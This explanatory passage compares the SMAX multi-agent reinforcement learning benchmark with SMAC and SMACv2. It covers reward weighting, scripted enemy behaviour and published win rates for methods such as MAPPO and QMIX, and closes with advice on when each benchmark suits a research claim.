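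SMAX's reward gives more weight to winning than SMAC's. In SMAC, the win bonus makes up a smaller share of the maximum reward as the enemy army grows, falling to 11 per cent in 27m_vs_30m. In SMAX, the bonus is always half of the maximum, so a team that kills 29 of the 30 marines but loses earns less than half.

The biggest change may be in how the enemy behaves. SMAC's enemies march to a fixed point and often fail to chase units that run away. In SMACv2, according to Rutherford and colleagues, they head for the nearest allied unit anywhere on the map, which requires information that no single unit has. They can also waste time switching between two targets at similar distances. SMAX's scripted enemies find opponents using only what each unit can see, and researchers can replace them with a learned team.

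Because the script needs no special information, agents could in principle copy it. Rutherford and colleagues argue that a 50 per cent win rate is therefore always achievable, and that anything lower is a failure to learn. This is a useful baseline that SMAC never had, but it ignores draws and works only for equal armies, since five marines using the same script as six opponents would probably lose.

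### Do the same methods win?

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, trained several standard methods in SMAX for 10 million steps, with five runs per method. The table compares the methods' average win rates, in per cent, with the medians that Yu and colleagues reported for SMAC in 2021 after up to 10 million steps.

| Scenario | MAPPO, SMAC | MAPPO, SMAX | QMIX, SMAC | QMIX, SMAX |
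|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89 | 3 | 76 | 4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84 | 3 | 83 | 1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88 | 99 | 9 | 75 |

SMAX's battles have the same names as SMAC's but are different battles, a problem the field has had since 2017. 6h_vs_8z, one of SMAC's "super hard" scenarios, is nearly solved in SMAX, while the standard methods almost never win SMAX's 5m_vs_6m. The better enemy script may explain why 5m_vs_6m is so hard, but nobody has tested it separately from the other changes. The battle can be won: Kim and colleagues' method, which estimates each agent's contribution over several steps and reuses stored battles, won 94 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent without the stored battles.

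The overall ranking of the methods is more stable. On Kim and colleagues' six SMAX tasks, MAPPO averages 47 per cent, QMIX 39, VDN 32 and COMA 31. In SMAC, QMIX also beat VDN and COMA in 2019, and MAPPO beat QMIX in 2021.

In individual scenarios, results in SMAX often differ from those in StarCraft II. In SMAX's 6h_vs_8z, VDN won 96 per cent of the time, QMIX 75 per cent and COMA 80 per cent, although COMA never won that scenario in SMAC in 2019. Rutherford and colleagues also found that MAPPO's central critic gave it a significant advantage over independent PPO in SMAX, whereas the two had finished only three points apart in SMAC. The two leading methods changed order in battles with random armies. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX generally did better than MAPPO in SMACv2, but in SMAX's version with five units a side, MAPPO won 75 per cent of the time and QMIX 60 per cent. Training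 settings differed between these studies, so the simulator may not be the only cause.

Researchers comparing two new methods have good reason to use SMAX. It allows many more runs, its code is open, and JaxMARL gives its environments version numbers, so researchers can notice when the rules change. Rutherford and colleagues also recommend running all the SMAX scenarios, which would prevent researchers from choosing only those that suit their method. But researchers who want to claim an improvement on a published SMAC score still need to use the same build of StarCraft II that produced that score.
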